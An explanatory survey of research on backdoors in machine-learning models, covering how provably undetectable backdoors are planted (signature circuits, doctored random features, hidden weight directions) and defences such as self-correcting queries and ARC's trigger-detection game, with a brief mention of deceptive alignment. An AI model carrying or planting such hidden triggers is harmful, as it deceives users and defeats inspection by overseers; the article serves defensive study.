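# Defending against AI backdoors without finding them, and what a verifying state could apply to a rival's model

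## Why a backdoor might be disarmed without being found

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden change that makes the model behave as an attacker wants on certain inputs and normally on almost all others. A trigger is an input, or a feature of an input, that activates the backdoor. Anyone who trains a model can plant a backdoor, and users may never notice it because they are unlikely to come across a trigger by accident. This is a risk whenever one party relies on a model that another party trained. The two parties are usually a supplier and a customer, but they can also be a rival state that built a model and a verifying state that wants assurance that the model has no secret behaviour, or at least that any secret behaviour will do no harm.

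Computer scientists have known since 2022 that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical inspection of the model. But a defender who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to detect a trigger when it appears in an input, or to use the model in a way that stops triggers from working.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that hires an outside company to build a model for screening tax returns. A human auditor reviews the returns that the model flags, and the authority approves the rest. The model is 90% accurate, which the authority can confirm by testing it on its own set of returns. But for every possible return there is also some tiny edit, perhaps writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", that makes the model pass the return as honest. Only the company's secret key reveals which edit will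 work, and the company sells the edits to tax evaders. The authority's accuracy check doesn't reveal the backdoor because ordinary filers almost never make the right edit by chance.

### What "undetectable" means

With black-box access, the tax authority can only submit returns and read the model's answers. With white-box access, it also has the weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes, and can observe the model's internal activity on any return.

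*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the tax authority's problem. The attacker replaces an honest training procedure with two procedures. The first trains a model and outputs a secret key. The second takes any input and uses the key to produce a nearby input on which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the attacker's models from honestly trained ones.

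In cryptography, a test is "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible key of n bits is not efficient, since it takes about 2ⁿ steps, and it is already infeasible for a few hundred bits. An efficient test may make random choices and may err. It succeeds if it outputs "backdoored" more often for the attacker's models than for honest ones. For an undetectable backdoor, the difference between these two rates shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other fixed power of n as n grows.

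Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an attacker who meets this standard has also delivered a model about as accurate as an honest one. However, the standard compares the suspect model with the output of one particular honest procedure, so a defender who does not know what honest training would have looked like is in a worse position than the definition suggests. The standard also describes what happens as n grows, without specifying how large a real network must be before the guarantee applies.

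### The two constructions of 2022

The more general of the two constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signer holds a secret signing key and publishes a verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature on a message. Nobody without the signing key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

The attacker reserves part of each input for a signature, for instance the least significant digits of its numbers, and adds a circuit to the original model that checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit outputs whatever answer one designated bit of the input specifies. Otherwise, it passes on the original model's answer. To make a trigger, the attacker sets the designated bit, signs the input and writes the signature into it, which changes at most n + 1 bits for an n-bit signature.

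A tester with black-box access could tell the two models apart only by submitting a validly signed input, which would require forging a signature. Queries therefore can't detect the backdoor as long as secure signatures exist. Secure signatures exist if one-way functions do (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which is about the weakest assumption used in cryptography. The 2022 construction does not hide the checking circuit, so someone with white-box access might well spot it in the weights. That person would then know about the backdoor but still be unable to construct a trigger. Even someone who had collected many used triggers couldn't make a new one, which would suit a state worried about others copying its methods.

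The other construction withstands white-box access, but only for a simple kind of model with one hidden layer, trained by a method with the name random Fourier features. Such a model computes

sign of Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where x is the input and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of gᵢ and x. The trainer draws each vector gᵢ at random from a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution, draws each bᵢ at random too, and never adjusts them afterwards. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

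A malicious trainer first picks a secret key k, a vector with few nonzero entries. It then draws the gᵢ from a doctored distribution that looks Gaussian, except that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is always very close to a half-integer such as 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. The rest of the training follows the prescribed procedure and uses the prescribed data. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker submits x + k in place of x. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the answer flips.

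A defender who has all the weights and the training data may still be unable to tell whether a model has a backdoor. Suppose an efficient test could separate doctored models from honest ones. Anyone could then find out whether a batch of vectors had been doctored by training a model on top of them and running the test. Earlier work had proved that task at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, the problem is to find a very short step between grid points, in the worst case and even with a quantum computer. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same problems being hard. A related construction, for a one-layer network with the common ReLU activation (which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero), hides a direction along which the random weights vary slightly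 more than they should. This construction relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm solves "sparse PCA", the problem of detecting such a direction when it involves only a few coordinates.

In both of these white-box constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. But the trigger is easy to copy, because the attacker adds the same k to every input. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later pointed out that in the random-feature construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key does. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no advantage over someone searching for adversarial examples, the small deliberate input changes that cause errors in ordinary models too. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds.

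### How far the 2026 papers go

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes the restriction to efficient tests. Its backdoor evades even tests with unlimited computing power, up to a small advantage that vanishes as the network grows. The result covers deep feedforward networks whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m and stays fixed during training, and whose later layers neither stretch nor squash distances too much. The best possible test gains an advantage of roughly √(m/n), and adding up the squares of the matrix entries achieves about that much. In the paper's demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, n is 784 and m is 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. The bound therefore guarantees an attacker little concealment at that size, though the paper leaves the exact advantage open. While the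 2022 backdoors flip an answer, this one lets its owner take any input and find a distinct one that the model maps to almost the same output, which could produce a false match in a system that compares images.

Two other papers study networks that people use, in both cases image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) take a pre-trained model (a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 or a Vision Transformer) and alter its last, fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10 photographs, triggers produced the attacker's chosen class between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by as much as 9 percentage points, depending on the network and dataset, and a careful customer with a benchmark might notice a drop that large. Assuming that sparse PCA is computationally hard, they prove that the backdoored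 model can't feasibly be distinguished from a copy of the original with random noise added, but not that it can't be distinguished from the original itself. They justify this comparison by arguing that the noisy copy classifies nearly everything as the original does, so any sound detector has to pass it as clean.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that no ordinary training run produces weights like that. The objection seems right for backdoors of that kind. If the added noise is recognizable, a verifying state could refuse every model that carries it, and accept that it will sometimes refuse a harmless one. Eggen and colleagues' own backdoor, in ResNet18 and Vision Transformer classifiers, strengthens a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture that nobody can detect it in practice, but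 do not prove it. They limit the conjecture to defenders who cannot train clean models for comparison, which is a more reasonable assumption for a small business than for a state.

Building such a backdoor may not require a cryptographer. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the 2022 random-feature backdoor with two ordinary scientific Python libraries. Their statistical tests detected no difference from clean models in either the weights or the outputs. They did not try to reproduce the argument that ties detection to lattice problems, so their result is more a sign that the construction is practical than a test of the theorem.

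No paper here proves white-box undetectability for a large language model trained in the usual way. An earlier construction by Kalavasis and co-authors uses program obfuscation and does apply to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that it is far from practical and that even its honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorems therefore leave open whether inspection would find a backdoor in a rival's language model, and a verifying state should not assume that it would.

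### Static detection, runtime detection and neutralization

Everything so far concerns static detection, which means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without being given a trigger. A defender can also try runtime detection or neutralization. Runtime detection means deciding whether a particular input is a trigger before the model answers it. Neutralization means making a possible backdoor ineffective without deciding whether it exists.

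The 2022 theorems leave runtime detection open because a static test has only the model, while a runtime detector also receives a trigger during an attack. The defender could not have produced that trigger alone. In the signature construction, a defender watching the network's internals would see a circuit switch on that had been inactive on every previous input. In the random-feature construction, someone with both an original input and its triggered version could recover k by subtracting one from the other. Checking whether ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is near a half-integer for every i would then expose a backdoor that no efficient test could have found before the attack. A real defender normally sees only the triggered version, so this does not provide a working detector, but it shows how much the impossibility result depends on the defender never having seen a trigger.

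The theorems don't apply to neutralization for a different reason, because it doesn't require the defender to decide whether the model has a backdoor. A defender can trivially neutralize any backdoors by discarding the model and training a new one from scratch, without ever learning whether the old model had any. The practical question is whether a defender can neutralize them for less than the cost of a new model while keeping most of the old one's usefulness.

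A defender that can clean a model still cannot detect a backdoor by comparing the model before and after cleaning. The comparison would reveal the backdoor only on an input that triggers it, and the defender cannot find such an input without the key. The defender may see that cleaning changed some answers, but cleaning can also change a few answers of a model that has no backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues explained the idea in 2024 with an analogy they credit to Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper. People cannot see the germs on their hands, but they wash anyway, because washing removes any germs and does no harm if there are none. The analogy assumes that the soap works, so the defence needs an effective way to clean a model. Zamir and his colleagues had already analysed one candidate in 2022, averaging a model's outputs over randomly altered copies of the input, and found that it helps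 only against triggers that change the input by less than a known amount. They also found that further training can leave a signature backdoor intact. The 2024 paper proves that, for certain kinds of task, a model can be cleaned by correcting its answers with queries at random points.

### A rival state as the builder

Much of the research on backdoors assumes a fairly weak attacker, who slips corrupted examples into a dataset that someone else uses for training and so influences the model only indirectly. Choudhary and colleagues note that this poisoning can leave separable traces in the model's internal representations that detectors can look for. But a party that controls the weights can edit them directly and test the result against published detectors before handing the model over.

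A rival state that builds the model has all of these powers. It chooses the data, the architecture and the training procedure, generates the random numbers, and can rewrite the weights after training. If the two states have negotiated the terms of an inspection, it also knows beforehand which tests its model will face. A defence's success against data poisoners alone is therefore weak evidence that it would work against such a state.

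One response is to make the builder prove, with cryptographic methods for verified computation, that it ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. That proof would not rule out the random-feature backdoor, because the malicious trainer does run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed this out in 2022 and listed ways to close the gap. The verifier could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it sampled them properly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. These fixes suit a client who knows which algorithm it wants and is only renting computers. They consider the problem considerably harder when the builder also contributes the expertise, as it does in the verifying state's case. The rival designed the model for its own purposes, and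 the verifying state may not know what an honest version of the training run would have been.

The rival does not control the ground truth, the correct answers that the model is meant to approximate. A rival that chooses every weight in a tax-screening model still cannot change which returns were fraudulent. The 2024 proofs rely on this. They assume something about the pattern of correct answers, and nothing about the model except what the defender can check for itself. This gives the defender a usable starting point for tax returns or medical scans, but it is much less clear what the correct answers are, or who would certify them, when a model drafts strategy papers or negotiates.

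## Correcting answers by querying the model at random points

When a simple rule links the correct answers to different questions, anyone who knows a few of them can work out another. A verifying state can then ask a rival's model other, randomly chosen questions and work out the answer it wants from the replies, instead of trusting the model's direct answer. A backdoor that changes only a small share of the model's answers will rarely affect the replies to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues built their 2024 defence on this idea and published the final version in June 2025 at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing.

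### Programs that correct themselves

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on unreliable programs. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, so results wrap round after n − 1 as hours do on a clock. The program gives a wrong result on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To get x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u's cancel, so the final result is x + y whenever all three calls are right.

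If the three calls err independently, at least one fails in about 39% of attempts (1 − 0.85³). Since this is less than half, the user can repeat the procedure with fresh values of u and take the most common result. The chance of a wrong final result falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

This works because the errors are random. The query for x + u always has x as its first number, so an attacker could defeat the procedure by corrupting every sum that starts with that x, which is only one sum in n. To withstand a deliberate attacker, each query taken by itself must look like a random draw from all possible inputs.

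Functions that allow this are "randomly self-reducible". Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, define the property with the equation

f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(u_k)),

where r is random, the query points u₁ to u_k depend on x and r, and p is a fixed rule for recovering the answer. Each query point must be uniformly distributed over the inputs, whatever x is, though the points may depend on one another. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the notion in the 1980s to show that if a problem behind an encryption scheme is hard on some inputs, it is also hard on typical ones. The backdoor defence uses the same argument in reverse: a model that is right on typical inputs can supply the right answer on every input.

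### What counts as a clean answer

A mitigator is a procedure that uses a suspect model to produce clean answers. It can query the model and may also use labelled samples, which are inputs paired with their correct answers. A local mitigator returns a clean answer for a single input, while a global mitigator outputs a whole clean model.

The defender has no backdoor-free copy of the model to compare with, so it isn't obvious what "clean" should mean. Goldwasser and colleagues view the attack very broadly. Many different functions reach a given accuracy on a task, and an attacker picks one of them with bad intent. To take that choice away from the attacker, the defender settles on an ideal distribution of models before seeing the suspect model. This distribution depends only on the task, and could be the models that the defender's own honest training would produce. A mitigator is secure if,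 for every suspect model that is accurate enough, the mitigator's output is accurate and essentially the same as a draw from the ideal distribution.

The same ideal must work for every accurate suspect model, however cunningly an attacker chose it. Replacing an honest model with a backdoored one therefore barely changes the defense's output. The paper compares this with differential privacy, which guarantees that published statistics look essentially the same whether or not any one person's data was included.

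"Essentially the same" has a strong version and a weaker one. Under the strong version, which the global mitigator achieves, even a test with unlimited computing power has a negligible chance of distinguishing the output from one drawn from the ideal. The weaker version, for models that output numbers, requires that for every input the mitigator's answer lie within some distance δ of the ideal answer, except with negligible probability.

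The weaker version still lets the attacker place the answer anywhere within δ of the ideal. That would hardly matter for a price estimate, but if an official approves every case that scores above 50, the attacker can decide the cases whose ideal score is within δ of 50. The defender can reduce this influence by adding a random offset to the answer and rounding it. If the rounding step is 10δ, the attacker can change the distribution of the rounded answer by at most about 10 percentage points, but the error can grow to 11δ.

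Checking that the suspect model is accurate enough takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled samples for an error rate of about ε. The defender generally has to assume that the ground truth has the required structure, such as being close to linear. If that assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds. Even if it is roughly true, the ideal answer that the mitigator returns may differ from the correct one. On an unusual input where the truth departs from the linear pattern, the defender gets the same wrong answer that an honestly trained linear model would have given.

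### Cleaning one answer when the ground truth is nearly linear

A linear function here means a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. Suppose each input consists of n numbers and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, such as a ball. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The defender wants the answer at an input x*, which the attacker may have chosen.

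Along any straight line through the region, a linear function of n numbers behaves like an ordinary straight-line graph, and two points are enough to determine a straight line. The local mitigator uses this as follows:

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
2. Follow the line from x* through x to the edge of the region, and draw another point x′ on it, in such a way that x′ is also uniformly distributed over the region.
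3. Query the model at x and x′, but not at x*.
4. Fit a straight line to the two answers and extend it back to x*. If x and x′ lie at distances r and r′ from x*, and the model's answers are f(x) and f(x′), the estimate is (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′).
5. Repeat with fresh pairs of points, and return the median of the estimates.

A one-dimensional example shows how this defeats a backdoor. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 10, and the correct answer is 2x + 1. The rival's model is right everywhere except between 3.75 and 4.25, a twentieth of the range, where it answers 100. The defender wants the answer at x* = 4, which is 9. If the random points are 7.5 and 9, the model answers 16 and 19, and the line through those answers gives 9 at x* = 4. If the defender is unlucky and draws 4.1 and 9, the model answers 100 and 19, and the line gives about 102 at x* = 4.

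Each point, taken alone, has a 5% chance of landing in the corrupted stretch, so a fit goes wrong at most 10% of the time. The median of 21 independent fits can be wrong only if at least 11 of them are. If each goes wrong 10% of the time, this happens with a probability of about 1.35 in a million. The size of the false answers makes no difference. If the model answered a billion instead of 100, a single bad fit would ruin an average, but the median would still be 9.

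The theorem also allows for small errors everywhere. It requires that the correct answers lie within δ/20n of some linear function on at least 99% of inputs, and that the suspect model's answers lie within δ/20n of the correct answers on at least 99% of inputs. It then guarantees an answer within δ of that linear function at every x*. The procedure discards pairs of points that lie close together, because they give unreliable extrapolations, and keeps at least one pair in eight on average. If the defender chooses a number s and draws 320s pairs, the probability of failure is at most 4e⁻ˢ. For any n, setting s to 20 means 6,400 pairs, at most 12,800 queries and a failure probability below one in a hundred million.

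The proof treats the suspect model as a fixed function whose answers don't depend on earlier queries. This matters because all the lines drawn for one input pass through x*. If the model had a memory, it could use two pairs of queries to compute where their lines cross, which would reveal the input the defender was asking about. A defender that runs its own copy of the model can rule this out by resetting it after every query.

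### Where the query points have to lie

Randomized smoothing queries the model close to x*, where the correct answers are nearly the same as at x*. An attacker can corrupt all the points near x*, so that every nearby query returns the attacker's answer. This causes no visible loss of accuracy because, in many dimensions, the neighbourhood of a point contains almost none of the region. In a 20-dimensional ball centred at x*, for example, the points within half the radius make up 1/2²⁰ of the volume, or about one in a million.

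Another method, standard in modular arithmetic but unreliable in a ball, queries the model at a random point u and at x* − u, then adds the two answers. For a linear function without a constant term, the correct answers at these points add up to the correct answer at x*. In modular arithmetic, x* − u wraps round and is itself uniformly distributed. In a ball, nothing wraps round and the distribution of x* − u depends on x*, so a model's accuracy on typical inputs is no evidence about its answer at x* − u.

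That point may not lie in the region. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, and a random u is nearly at right angles to x*. If the ball has radius 1 and x* is at distance a from the centre, x* − u is at a distance of about √(1 + a²), which is outside the ball. No accuracy test covers inputs outside the ball, so the attacker can set the model's answers there freely.

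The defender should draw x′ from the line between x* and the edge, with the probability of a distance r from x* proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of dimensions. This favours points near the edge as strongly as a uniform draw from the whole region would. If x′ were drawn evenly along the line instead, with x* at the centre of the 20-dimensional ball, half of all draws would land within half the radius. That inner part holds about a millionth of the volume, so the attacker can corrupt it with almost no effect on the model's measured accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that under the rⁿ⁻¹ rule x′ has exactly the same distribution as x, for any bounded convex region and any x*. The accuracy that the defender measured on ordinary inputs therefore applies to both query points.

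### The price in accuracy

Both points tend to lie near the far end of the line, so the gap between them is usually only about 1/n of the line's length. Extrapolating from two points this close together to a distant one magnifies any small error in the model's answers by a factor proportional to n. The model must therefore be accurate to within δ/20n for the defender to get answers accurate to within δ. With 1,000 input numbers, a defender who wants answers to within 1 unit needs a model that is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on 99% of inputs.

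In return, the mitigator itself uses no labelled samples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number proportional to n. Checking the model's accuracy does take some labelled samples, but their number doesn't grow with n. Still, a state that knows its task is nearly linear can usually train its own model, since linear regression is about the easiest kind of training. Needing fewer labelled samples matters only if n is large, labelled data are scarce and the rival's model is extremely precise, which seems a rare combination.

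The method extends to polynomials, which are sums of products of the input numbers. The degree d is the largest number of factors in any product. Along a line, such a polynomial has one variable and degree at most d, so its values at d + 1 points determine it. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from a lecture by the paper's co-author Neekon Vafa, gives the version for arithmetic modulo a prime. The defender picks a random direction b and queries the model at x* + b, x* + 2b and so on, up to x* + (d + 1)b. Each point is uniformly distributed, so if the model errs on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all d + 1 answers are right with probability at least two thirds. The defender then reconstructs the one-variable polynomial from the answers and evaluates it at x*.

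With ordinary real numbers, small errors grow much faster than in the linear case. For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, a defender who wants an answer within δ needs a model accurate to δ divided by 4(80nd²)ᵈ, the factor given in the proof. For a quadratic in ten variables this factor is about 41 million, so getting answers to within 1 unit requires a model with errors below one 41-millionth of a unit on nearly all inputs. The defender still makes only s(d + 1) queries and again needs no labelled samples, whereas learning the polynomial from scratch would take at least n to some power proportional to d.

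A better algorithm could not remove this loss entirely, at least if it has to come close to the true answer. For example, the ground truth on a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions could be zero everywhere, or it could be (1 − ‖x‖²)², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. These two functions differ by 1 at the centre, but by less than 1/10,000 on all but a fraction e⁻⁵⁰ of inputs, because almost all of the volume lies near the surface. A model that answers zero everywhere is therefore accurate on almost all inputs in either case, and no number of queries to it can show which function is correct at the centre.

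For linear functions, Goldwasser and colleagues reduced the loss by using some labelled samples, provided that the noise in their labels is symmetric and the attacker doesn't control it. In the basic method, an attacker can shift every estimate in the same direction by adding small systematic errors to the model. The improved method estimates this shift by comparing the model's answers with the sample labels, then subtracts it. The corrected estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over the mitigator's random choices equals the ideal answer, but the attacker can still make individual answers more erratic.

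For large n, a model accurate to δ/n then gives answers within δ/n^(1/10), using about √n · ln n labelled samples. The proof gives this rate only when n exceeds roughly 10⁵¹. For s samples, it bounds the error by δ(1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4)), which falls below δ only after about 5,500 samples. The method may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

### Cleaning a whole model at once

The global mitigator handles yes-or-no tasks in which each input is a string of n bits, written as +1 and −1, and all strings are equally likely. Every function of such a string is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some chosen set of the bits. The weights are the function's Fourier coefficients. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

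½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃),

which has four coefficients of size ½ and no others. A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size, so the majority of three bits is ½-heavy.

Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits and the correct label is the majority of three of them, but the defender doesn't know which three. The rival supplies a model that errs on at most 1 input in 576, the most the theorem allows when τ is ½. The proof shows that a model this accurate has coefficients within 1/6 of the true function's. So in the suspect model, the four genuine parities have coefficients of at least 1/3, and all other parities have coefficients of at most 1/6.

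The defender then runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a tool from cryptography that finds a function's large coefficients by querying it. The algorithm sorts the possible parities into groups, estimates the combined squared weight of each group, discards the groups with low weight and splits the others until only single parities remain. With a threshold between 1/6 and 1/3, it returns the same four parities for every model that is accurate enough, except with negligible probability. The defender can then discard the suspect model, estimate the four coefficients afresh from labelled samples, and use the sum of the parities, weighted by these estimates, as the clean model.

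The attacker can influence the clean model only through the list of parities, and the list is almost always the same. A backdoor that flips the answers on a rare, secret set of inputs is too small to add or remove a parity. The method would fail if the attacker were allowed a much larger error. With a mean squared error of τ², the attacker could delete one of the genuine parities from the model, and the defender would never learn that it was missing.

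This approach is most useful when finding the relevant parities is the slow part of learning. This is true of yes-or-no functions of degree up to log₂ n, which include any function that depends on only log₂ n of the bits and any decision tree that checks at most log₂ n individual bits on any input. Such functions are 2/n-heavy. The known method for learning them from random labelled samples takes a number of steps that grows like n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists, even for the functions that depend on only log₂ n bits. The mitigator takes polynomial time because it can query the suspect model, so a model from an untrusted source can be useful even though the defender then discards it.

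However, the suspect model has to be extremely accurate. For 1,024 bits, the theorem allows it to err on about 1 input in 38 million. Confirming an error rate that low with 95% confidence would take more than 100 million labelled samples, even if the model got every one of them right. This is still far less work than the known learning method at that size, which would take around 10³⁰ steps. But few real classifiers come close to such accuracy.

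### Tasks for which cleaning is no cheaper than retraining

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no such method can beat retraining for every possible distribution of data. They start with the case where the suspect model always answers correctly. A mitigator is then a method for learning a task from labelled samples and from queries that return correct answers. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman shows that the queries don't help if such a method has to work for every distribution.

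In the proof, a learner draws a moderately large set of labelled samples and runs the mitigator as if these were the only possible inputs. Because the learner already knows their labels, it can answer the mitigator's queries itself, without a model. The number of samples it needs grows with the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A mitigator that worked for all distributions would therefore need at least as many resources as learning from scratch, up to constant factors.

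This result does not apply to the mitigators described above because they work only for particular distributions. They need inputs spread evenly over the whole region or over all bit strings, and a finite set of samples is not spread that way.

Cleaning can be pointless even when inputs are evenly spread. Suppose a separate coin flip decided the correct answer for each string of n bits. Knowing some answers would then reveal nothing about the others. A mitigator that uses k labelled samples and q queries learns at most k + q answers and has to guess the rest. A learner could do equally well with about 2(k + q) labelled samples and no model. This result assumes black-box access, as do all the paper's mitigators. The authors suggest that a defender might do better by exploiting a network's architecture or reading its weights, but they don't give a method.

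### The search for more tasks with the right structure

The paper's tax-screening model illustrates the threat, but the theorems don't cover it. Nobody has shown that fraud labels are close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a Fourier-heavy function, and tax returns are not spread evenly over all possible entries. The same problem is more obvious with image classifiers. A uniformly random grid of pixels looks like static, and a model's accuracy on photographs doesn't predict its answers on static. To use the method on real data, a defender would need a way to turn one case into several random but realistic cases whose correct answers together determine the answer to the original one.

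*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) still describes the 2024 local results as covering linear and low-degree polynomial regression. In other follow-up work, Erata and colleagues built Bitween, a program that tries to find new self-reductions automatically. It evaluates a function at related random points, searches by regression for an equation linking the values, and checks the equation symbolically. Using five standard query forms (x + r, x − r, x·r, x and r), it found reductions for 43 of 80 mathematical functions. When a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, proposed further forms, the total rose to 64.

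One of the discoveries was the first known reduction for the sigmoid σ, an S-shaped function that many neural networks use:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

All 80 functions have known formulas, so a defender could compute them without any untrusted model. An equation like this one is also not yet a defence. In the experiments, x and r lie between −10 and 10, so x + r falls outside that range a quarter of the time. That doesn't matter for finding an equation, but it would give an attacker the same opportunity as the point x* − u in a ball. Still, a program that can find such equations for functions nobody had solved by hand makes it more plausible that other useful tasks have this structure too.

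No one has shown that language tasks are randomly self-reducible. As of April 2026, Alam and Saalmann list it as an open question whether natural language has this property "in any meaningful way". Asking a language model the same question in many different wordings would not be enough, because paraphrases stay close to the original question, like points near x*. An attacker who wanted false answers about one treaty or one weapon could corrupt every question on the subject and barely affect the model's average accuracy. The defender would need questions on unrelated subjects whose answers settle the original one, and it is hard to imagine such questions for most of what a state would ask the model.

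Language tasks also tend to have more than one acceptable answer, whereas a median or majority vote relies on correct answers agreeing. Gluch and colleagues had the same problem in a related setting, where the defender trains its own model and the attacker only chooses the inputs. Their defence can treat disagreement between two answers as a sign that one is wrong in classification, but not in generative tasks, where two different answers may both be valid.

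## Flagging triggers one input at a time: the attacker–defender game

Correcting a model's answers works only when the defender knows something about the pattern of correct answers, and nobody knows such a pattern for language. In runtime detection, the defender has the model and one input, and only has to decide whether that input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this task into a formal game and worked out when the defender can win. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization in Berkeley, and the final version appeared at ITCS 2025, a theoretical computer science conference.

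### The four moves

In this game, the model takes an input of n bits and answers yes or no. Both players know which class of functions the model belongs to, such as all decision trees up to a certain size or all networks with a given architecture. The attacker also knows the defender's method in advance.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and picks an original function f from the class.
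2. Chance draws one input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker, having seen x*, picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender has white-box access to the function it receives and can evaluate it on as many random inputs as it likes. It has no other source of correct answers. A class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so only confidence above one half is useful.

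In the tax example, f is the honest screening model and x* is the return of some taxpayer who happens to offer the company a bribe. The company then alters the model so that it passes this return, and perhaps a few others. When the return arrives, the authority has to notice that the model's answer doesn't fit its answers to other returns.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

If the attacker picked the trigger, the original and the backdoored function would be interchangeable. The attacker could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, choose an input where they differ as the trigger, and call either function the original.

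The order of the moves is just as important. Consider a class in which each function outputs yes on exactly one n-bit input and no on all the others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, it could pick the f that outputs yes on x*, then move the yes to another random input to get f*. Whatever the coin flip decides, the defender would see a function with its one yes at a random place, together with an input that gets a no. The defender could only guess, even though the class is very simple.

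Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f before x* is drawn at random. The random x* is then almost never the one input where f outputs yes, so f outputs no on x* and f* has to output yes. A defender who flags every input that gets a yes wins nearly every time.

A rival state doesn't have to draw its trigger at random. It can choose one that would be unusual in ordinary traffic, such as a message containing a secret password. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges a similar mismatch in its motivating application, the worry that an AI system might learn on its own to behave well in training and badly afterwards. Nothing draws the trigger at random there either. Assuming a random trigger is more natural when the rival can't control which input will matter, for example if it wants the model to misread one particular satellite image that somebody else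 took.

### Relearning the model and taking a vote

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on d, the VC dimension of the class (the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way). For example, rules of the form "audit every return with an income above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of t audits the poorer of two taxpayers without also auditing the richer. In a class with a small VC dimension, a function's answers to some inputs constrain its answers to others, so one reversed answer tends to look inconsistent with the others.

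Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that an attacker can limit that probability to the larger of 1 − ½(d − 1)ε and one half. The defender is therefore nearly certain to win if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

The attacker's half of the proof starts from a set of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives d − 1 of these inputs a probability of ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and chooses the labels of the d − 1 inputs by coin flips. To plant the backdoor, it reverses only the label of x*. The result is another set of coin-flip labels, and the class contains a function with those labels, so the defender cannot tell that anything has changed. The defender does better than guessing only when it receives the last input, because reversing that label would change too large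 a share of answers to count as a valid backdoor.

The defender's half relies on a result that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. They found a method that takes m − 1 random labelled examples of a function in the class and predicts its answer on a new random input, with an error rate of at most d/m. The defender uses it as follows:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs and record the suspect model's answers.
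2. From these answers alone, predict the answer to the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take the majority prediction.
4. Flag the input if the majority differs from the answer that the model actually gives.

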